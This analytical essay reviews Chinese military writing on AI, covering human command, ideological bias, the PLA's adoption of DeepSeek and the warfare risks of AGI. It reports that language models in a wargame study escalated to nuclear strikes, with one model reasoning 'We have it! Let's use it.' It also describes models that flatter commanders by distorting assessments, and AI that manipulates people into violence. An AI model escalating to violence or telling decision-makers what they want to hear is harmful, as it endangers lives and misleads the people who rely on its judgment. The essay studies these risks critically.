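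The point about originality is also weak. The success of AlphaZero, the self-taught Go program, shows that a program can find strategies nobody gave it, though it doesn't show that AI can outthink a general.

The unreliability of the models is enough to justify human command for now, but that argument weakens as they improve. The argument from accountability lasts longer because it does not depend on how well the models perform. A court martial can try a colonel for a reckless attack, but punishing a program achieves nothing. Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesman, made this argument in March 2026, when he objected that letting algorithms decide who lives and dies erodes the ethical restraints and responsibility that should govern war.

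The December article asks for a person to approve each action, but accountability requires only that some person answer for what the machine does. The article points out that even autonomous missile defences typically leave the final decision to a human operator. However, the American Phalanx gun, which protects ships, can fire by itself once the crew has set it to automatic, because an incoming missile may leave only seconds to react. The captain still answers for having switched it on. To justify requiring approval for each action, the article would also have to assume that people can fairly answer only for decisions they had the time and information to judge. That assumption is convincing for a brigade attack that takes hours to plan, but much less so for a missile ten seconds away.

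The article also leaves the division of labour between people and AI unclear. Its author favoured an arrangement in which "humans plan and AI executes", but also wanted machines to analyse data and suggest actions while people decide. Hu Yushan's proposal of March 2023, in which a model drafts the plan of action, fits only the second arrangement, where AI gives advice rather than carries out orders. The proposal also shows how human command can become a formality, because a commander could make the final decision by approving the draft after thirty seconds, having contributed almost nothing to it.

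Official statements are consistent with the newspaper's warnings. According to the South China Morning Post report, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in Peru in November 2024 that people, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. In September 2026 Xie Siqiang of the Academy of Military Sciences wrote in PLA Daily that biased data could magnify strategic misjudgment and that runaway autonomous systems could escalate a conflict. The Party probably also wants to keep humans in command because it controls the army through officers whom it appoints, educates and can dismiss, and it has no comparable hold over a model's decisions.

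### Foreign values and the Party's own

Ideological security is the Communist Party's aim of keeping hostile or unapproved political ideas from gaining influence. On 4 April 2023, PLA Daily printed a direct warning on the subject by Chen Dongheng and Xu Yan of the Academy of Military Sciences' institute for political work. In June 2024, researchers at a police university outside the PLA raised a similar concern about Western values in ChatGPT.

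Chen and Xu argued, in Irene Zhang's translation, that developers shape a model's political stance through their choice of training data. They wrote that Chinese made up only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's training text and that its English answers were much better than its Chinese ones. They thought that a free, friendly assistant wins people's trust and then supplies "standard answers" infused with American values. They compared this to the early internet, where cheap or free American products had made users dependent. They proposed that China build better technology of its own.

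This argument is partly sound, since training data and later adjustments do influence how a model answers political questions, and users rarely see those choices. The figure of 0.1 per cent helps to explain poor answers in Chinese, but it proves less than Chen and Xu wanted because the language of a text does not determine its politics. Plenty of English writing is hostile to American policy. OpenAI also did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so relatively few people there could have confided in it.

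The argument applies more closely to a Chinese military model built on an American one, a case Chen and Xu did not discuss in the translated passages. ChatBIT's developers started from LLaMA, whose general training they had not chosen, and added a small amount of training on military dialogue. Any political leanings LLaMA had could easily survive that additional training. Cheung notes that Chinese researchers complained of LLaMA's biases and its shortage of Chinese text.

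The Party's own restrictions create another problem, which Baughman did not find mentioned in the Chinese military articles collected for the 2023 study. Article 4 of China's Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, requires services to uphold "socialist core values" and bans content that incites subversion of state power. It also requires providers to improve the accuracy and reliability of their models' output. These requirements conflict when the accurate answer is forbidden. Baughman quotes a Chinese chief executive's joke that the country's models cannot count to ten because they would have to say eight and nine, a reference to the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989.

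The authors' silence is weak evidence that they saw no problem. Most of the articles came out before the rules took effect, although the government had published a draft on 11 April. An officer writing in a Party newspaper could also hardly describe censorship as a technical defect. The rules apply to services for the public, so they do not directly bind a model that a headquarters uses internally. But a military model built from a Chinese commercial one will still inherit the training that made the original acceptable to the censors.

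Haver warns that intelligence models built to conform with Party ideology, or trained on ideologically biased analysis, could make the PLA's assessments less objective. If an analyst asks how people in Taiwan would respond to a blockade, a model that has learned to repeat official positions may attribute any resistance to a few separatists, and a commander may then plan for a short campaign. Human analysts under political pressure can make the same mistake, but a model can repeat it in every headquarters at once and make it look like an independent opinion. In 2026, PLA Daily warned of a related problem, models that alter facts to suit their users' biases, as Liu (2026) reported in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*.

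Baughman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the "party problem" was unlikely to matter for pure engineering or technical applications. A model that predicts when a helicopter gearbox will fail does not need to discuss politically sensitive events such as the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. The risk is greatest in judgments about what foreign governments and populations will do, which are also the hardest for a commander to check before acting on them.

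## The discussion after DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and PLA Daily printed "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI" by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng the next day. *中共促進 AI 軍事應用之軍民融合策略初探*, Wang Hsiu-wen's Taiwanese study of how China turns civilian AI to military use, dates the release to 21 January. In either case, Rong and Hu must have written their full-page article before they could study the model, so their arguments predate any effect DeepSeek had. A complete English translation of the article is available.

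### AGI and the causes of war

Rong and Hu argue that AGI would do more than improve existing weapons because it would react faster than people, know more and, above all, speed up scientific progress. They are responding to people who think AI only improves existing weapons and who compare it to cyberweapons, which now seem less important than many countries once hoped. Rong and Hu do not discuss how long a discovery takes to become a weapon, which depends on factories and testing as well as ideas.

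They then take up a theory of the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who argued that wars start because states misjudge each other's strength or will. If AGI made such mistakes rarer, there might be fewer wars. For example, two states dispute a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. State A thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, and state B thinks its own chance is 60 per cent. A therefore expects to gain 60 from fighting, and B expects 50. They would need 110 between them to prefer peace, but there is only 100 to divide. If better intelligence corrects the estimates to 55 and 45 per cent, A expects 45 and B expects 35, which leaves 20 to bargain over.

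Rong and Hu accept that AGI could reduce miscalculation, but they doubt that this would end war. AGI is opaque and nobody has experience of using it, so it would create an "artificial intelligence fog" of its own. Precise predictions might also make leaders overconfident. Their best argument is that AGI would favour the attacker and so reward striking first. If both states in the example know the true odds, but whichever attacks first gains 15 percentage points, A would win 70 per cent of the time by attacking first and B 60 per cent. The two states' demands would again add up to 110 out of 100, although neither has misjudged anything.

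The argument is valid, but Rong and Hu give too little support for its premise that fast swarms of autonomous weapons would be hard to defend against. AGI could also help a defender detect and shoot down a swarm, and they give no reason to think the attacker would gain more.

### Deterrence and human control

Rong and Hu also ask whether AGI could become an "ultimate deterrent", a threat so powerful that nobody can use it. They see a dilemma, because AGI would deter much less if people kept the authority to fire the weapons, but giving AGI that authority would let a machine decide who lives and dies.

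The first half of the dilemma seems overstated. Nuclear powers have people decide whether to launch, and their weapons still deter, because an enemy only has to believe that retaliation would probably follow. Delegating the decision to a machine adds to deterrence mainly when an enemy could kill the leaders or cut their communications before they responded.

Other researchers linked to the PLA were more hopeful. *PLA Watch #1*, an Asia Society newsletter, summarises their analysis, which is separate from the PLA Daily article (Morris and Gao, 2025). The researchers thought AI could strengthen deterrence by helping states read each other's signals and decide faster. They also recognised that states might struggle to assess each other's AI, and called for arms control to cover it.

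Rong and Hu cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying he had never seen a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one. They conclude that AI must remain under human control and have human values, partly because people might misuse AI in a moment of passion or impulse. That is an odd reason to put a person in charge, but it makes more sense if "human control" means rules that bind several people, such as a requirement that two officers approve a launch.

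### The wargame study

To show the danger of giving AI the authority to fire, Rong and Hu cite wargaming research "at Cornell University" in which large models suddenly launched nuclear attacks, even in a neutral posture. The study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, who worked at Georgia Tech, Stanford, Northeastern University and the Hoover Institution's wargaming centre, not at Cornell. They had posted the paper on a preprint server that Cornell hosts, which probably explains the mistake.

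The researchers had eight copies of one language model each govern an imaginary country for 14 turns, each representing a day. The countries were named after colours and had histories loosely based on real states. On each turn, a model wrote down its private reasoning and then chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. A separate model summarised the consequences for everyone. The researchers did not tell the models that the world was simulated. They tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times.

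They scored every action by its severity: −2 for a peaceful step, 0 for an ordinary action, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use. A country that postured, attacked a neighbour and took one peaceful step on the same day would score 4 + 28 − 2 = 30. The table gives the results for the neutral scenario.

| Model | Violent actions, share of all actions | Nuclear actions, share of all actions | Nuclear actions per simulation | Average escalation score |
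|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 9.78 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.00% | 0.21% | 1.2 | 20.87 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% | 0 | 4.79 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.58% | 0.20% | 0.4 | 4.44 |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.65% | 7.08% | 20.4 | 19.10 |

GPT-3.5 averaged more than one nuclear action per simulated two weeks, a small share of the hundreds of actions the models took in each simulation. Llama-2-Chat used nuclear weapons despite having the lowest average score, so a low average does not make a model safe. GPT-4-Base, which lacked the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm, once justified a strike with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

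Rong and Hu were right that some models launched nuclear attacks, but GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none in any scenario. They also misdescribe the "neutral" scenario, in which no country had attacked another before the game began. The models had no instructions to behave neutrally, and some governed countries that wanted to change the world order. Morris and Gao repeat both the attribution to Cornell and the mistake about neutrality.

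The study is fair evidence against letting the models of 2023 launch weapons unsupervised, but much weaker evidence about AGI. Rivera and colleagues call it a proof of concept, and they did not test whether instructions to show restraint would have reduced the escalation. They also had no human players, though they point to earlier wargames in which people were more cautious. Their warning that people may carry out a model's advice with very little thought may matter more to the PLA, because PLA Daily's contributors mostly want people to make the final decision.

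### Whether war would still be war

In the last part of the article, Rong and Hu ask whether fighting between machines would still count as war, and whether a simulation could settle a conflict before anyone fought. They answer that war's form may change but its essence, forcing an enemy to submit, will not. Settling a war by simulation also has a practical problem, because a state that is keeping a weapon secret can't enter it in a shared simulation without losing the surprise, so it has good reason to reject the result.

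Rong and Hu also fear models that form close relationships with people. They borrow the historian Yuval Noah Harari's idea that computers would not need killer robots because they could get humans to pull the trigger. In 2023, contributors to PLA Daily had hoped to use language models to change foreigners' beliefs, but Rong and Hu worry that whoever controls a model that forms close relationships could weaken any population's will to fight, presumably including China's. They advise readers to embrace AGI boldly but cautiously, learn to cooperate with it, and guard against an enemy's surprise use of it.

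### PLA Daily on DeepSeek in 2025

It is hard to establish what claims or concerns PLA Daily published about DeepSeek in 2025. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, describe the PLA's interest in the company in detail. They cite procurement notices, conference papers, journals and civilian news, but no PLA Daily article. Morris and Gao's January 2025 issue covers the AGI article and two PLA Daily pieces on military information online, neither of which concerned DeepSeek.

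PLA Daily published so much about AI that it is unlikely to have ignored DeepSeek, the most famous Chinese model of the year. Foreign analysts probably turned to contracts and technical papers because these reveal more about what the PLA is buying. But it would be wrong to treat an engineer's conference paper as the newspaper's opinion.

### Other evidence from 2025

According to FDD's *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025), a brief from a Washington research institute, the South China Morning Post reported on 23 March that the PLA had begun using DeepSeek's models in a range of non-combat roles, including work in military hospitals. The PLA was also exploring whether the models could be useful in combat.

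Procurement records provide firmer evidence of demand. Over about six months, Cheung and Lau found dozens of documents on a PLA procurement platform that explicitly called for tools built on DeepSeek's models. Reuters, in an investigation carried by The Jerusalem Post, found a dozen PLA tenders in 2025 that referred to DeepSeek and one that referred to Qwen, a rival model from Alibaba. The two DeepSeek counts may be compatible, since Reuters counted only the tenders it had seen, and one purchase can generate several documents.

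Either number is small compared with the 25,000 or so notices the platform posts each day. That is about 4.5 million in six months, so 50 documents would be one in 90,000. Secret contracts would not appear there. The notices therefore show that parts of the PLA wanted DeepSeek and preferred it to Qwen, but not how widely the PLA uses it.

Private companies won most of the contracts that Cheung and Lau identified. One of the largest went to 100 Trust, a firm in Shanxi province that builds its computers mainly around Huawei's processors and AI chips. In 2025, a senior designer at the state aircraft maker AVIC, who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said the design team was using DeepSeek in its research.

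The most warlike example is the P60, a vehicle that the state arms company Norinco unveiled in February 2025. OODA Loop's *How China could use DeepSeek for an era of war*, which reproduces part of the Reuters report, describes it as running on DeepSeek and able to carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Norinco unveiled it within weeks of R1's release, so the company probably added DeepSeek to a vehicle it had already designed. It is unclear from the description whether the model steers the vehicle or only interprets orders, and a mistake would have very different consequences in each case.

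### Testing the technical claims

Engineers at military institutes made strong claims for DeepSeek in 2025. English-language readers know these claims mostly from Cheung and Lau's summaries. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology wrote that DeepSeek's design uses roughly 40 per cent less energy in training than "GPT-4-class" systems, with equal accuracy. OpenAI has not disclosed how much energy it used to train GPT-4, so there is no public figure to compare this with.

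DeepSeek reported that the final training of V3, the model from which it developed R1, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. At 700 watts each, the chips would have used about two gigawatt-hours, which is little energy for so large a model. Zhang Huimin (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1是怎样炼成的？*, attributes V3's efficiency to several techniques, including calculation with shorter numbers and a "mixture of experts" design, in which the network has many specialised parts and uses only a few of them for each fragment of text. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, or 5.5 per cent.

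The researchers presented the saving in training energy as essential for running models on equipment at the front. But DeepSeek had already done the training. A drone needs a model that uses little energy when it runs, and a figure for training energy doesn't measure that.

Memory is a bigger obstacle. Another paper put DeepSeek at about one-eighth of GPT-4's size, small enough for platforms such as drones. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, so outsiders can't check the ratio. DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design reduces computation but not memory use, because all the parameters have to be kept in memory in case they are needed. At four bits per parameter, V3 takes up about 335 gigabytes, over 50 times as much as a 13-billion-parameter model like ChatBIT.

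Researchers at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy were more sceptical. They judged R1 too large for small autonomous platforms and thought the "more compact" V3 would suit them better. They were right about R1 but wrong about V3 if they meant size, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model further, and the two have the same number of parameters. They may have meant that V3 is quicker, since R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers and can need many times as much calculation for the same question.

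DeepSeek also released much smaller versions of R1, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, and the smallest could run on a drone. The company made them by training other developers' models on R1's answers, so they are less capable than R1. Some are based on Meta's Llama models, so a unit running one of those still relies partly on an American product.

The claim of independence from foreign chips also needs qualifying. PLA researchers said DeepSeek could run on Huawei's less advanced processors, which is plausible, but DeepSeek trained V3 on American chips. The Decoder's *Reuters: Deepseek emerges as key AI partner in China’s military research* reports that Chinese military institutions were still using Nvidia hardware, including A100 chips covered by American export controls.

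The same technical literature contains serious doubts. Cheung and Lau report complaints about unstable response times, tests with too few samples, and V3's tendency to assign targets too aggressively. Other analysts feared that enemies could exploit DeepSeek's openly published components, or that people would lose track of how a lethal decision was made. They proposed several layers of security checks, among other remedies.

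### From a foreign product to a domestic one

The biggest change after January 2025 was in access to the models. In 2023, PLA Daily contributors were writing about an American service that OpenAI did not offer in mainland China. DeepSeek let anyone download its models' parameters, so a military unit could run a model on its own computers and train it further without sending secrets to an outside company.

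DeepSeek also weakened the argument that a foreign company would choose the PLA's values for it, but did not solve the problem of training models to satisfy Chinese censors. However, Haver judges it very likely that the PLA and the defence industry have built intelligence tools on models from the US companies Meta and OpenAI, as well as from DeepSeek and other Chinese developers.

The move from promise to deployment is clearest in offices and hospitals, where a person can check the output before much harm is done. The evidence for combat use consists largely of tenders, prototypes and proposals. A tender shows that a unit wants a system and a signed contract shows that it is willing to pay for one, but outsiders can't tell from either whether the system worked in an exercise, which is what the sceptics of 2023 most needed to know. DeepSeek did not supply the missing combat data either.

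### Urgency and distrust in 2026

The war in Iran gave PLA Daily a new reason for urgency. In its commentary on the US-Israeli campaign, as Liu summarises it, PLA Daily called AI a "core engine" of change in warfare and considered a rapid transformation inevitable. It wanted the PLA to prioritise battlefield awareness and early warning, with systems that track an enemy in real time and predict its intentions. Predicting intentions is harder than tracking, which depends largely on sensors, because an enemy may be undecided or trying to deceive.

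By then the paper was also reporting on AI in ordinary units. *用好AI为战斗力赋能，“虚拟战场”越来越接近实战* (Zhang Kejin, Li Bingfeng and Mao Zhipeng, 2026) describes a visit to a brigade of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles. The brigade had used AI to upgrade a simulator that some soldiers said had felt like a video game. The new version combines real troops with a simulated enemy and identifies which teams reacted slowly. In the exercise the reporters watched, jamming failed to stop a drone, which kept closing on the position while a crew tried to aim at it. The reporters praise the results without giving figures and do not mention a language model.

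A report from the armed police in Guangxi shows how far AI had spread among individual soldiers. He Jialong and Chen Xin (2026), in *莫让“AI帮手”成泄密缺口*, describe a soldier who wanted a better training plan and was about to type the unit's fitness standards and assessment rules into an AI app on a phone. A platoon leader stepped in because an outsider could piece such details together. The leader did not make the soldier delete the app, and the unit issued cards explaining what soldiers may ask. Running DeepSeek on a headquarters computer does not prevent soldiers from leaking information through apps on their phones.

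Contributors still disagreed about how much the technology could achieve by itself. In October 2026, one argued in PLA Daily that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons had changed war through organisation, tactics and command rather than through technology alone. A month later, PLA Daily's *浅析AI赋能机理* (2026) described AI as spreading rapidly through military affairs and changing in unprecedented ways how wars are won.

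One of the new warnings, published on 9 June 2026, concerned sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. According to Liu, the author blamed training methods and human feedback. Developers commonly ask people to compare answers, then train the model to produce the kind people prefer. If people slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree. The author feared that such a model would distort assessments and ignore alternatives to support a choice the commander had already made, and thought this far more dangerous in war than in daily life.

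An army can test a model for sycophancy by giving it the same reports twice, with officers saying once that they favour an attack at dawn and once that they favour waiting. If it recommends whatever they favour, its advice is worthless as a second opinion. Sycophancy is a particular problem for the PLA because its usual safeguard is to leave the final decision to a person. That works when commanders can spot the model's mistakes, but they are least likely to question the mistakes a sycophantic model makes. If both sides in a crisis relied on such models, each could become too confident of winning, and AI would then cause the miscalculation that Rong and Hu had hoped it might reduce.
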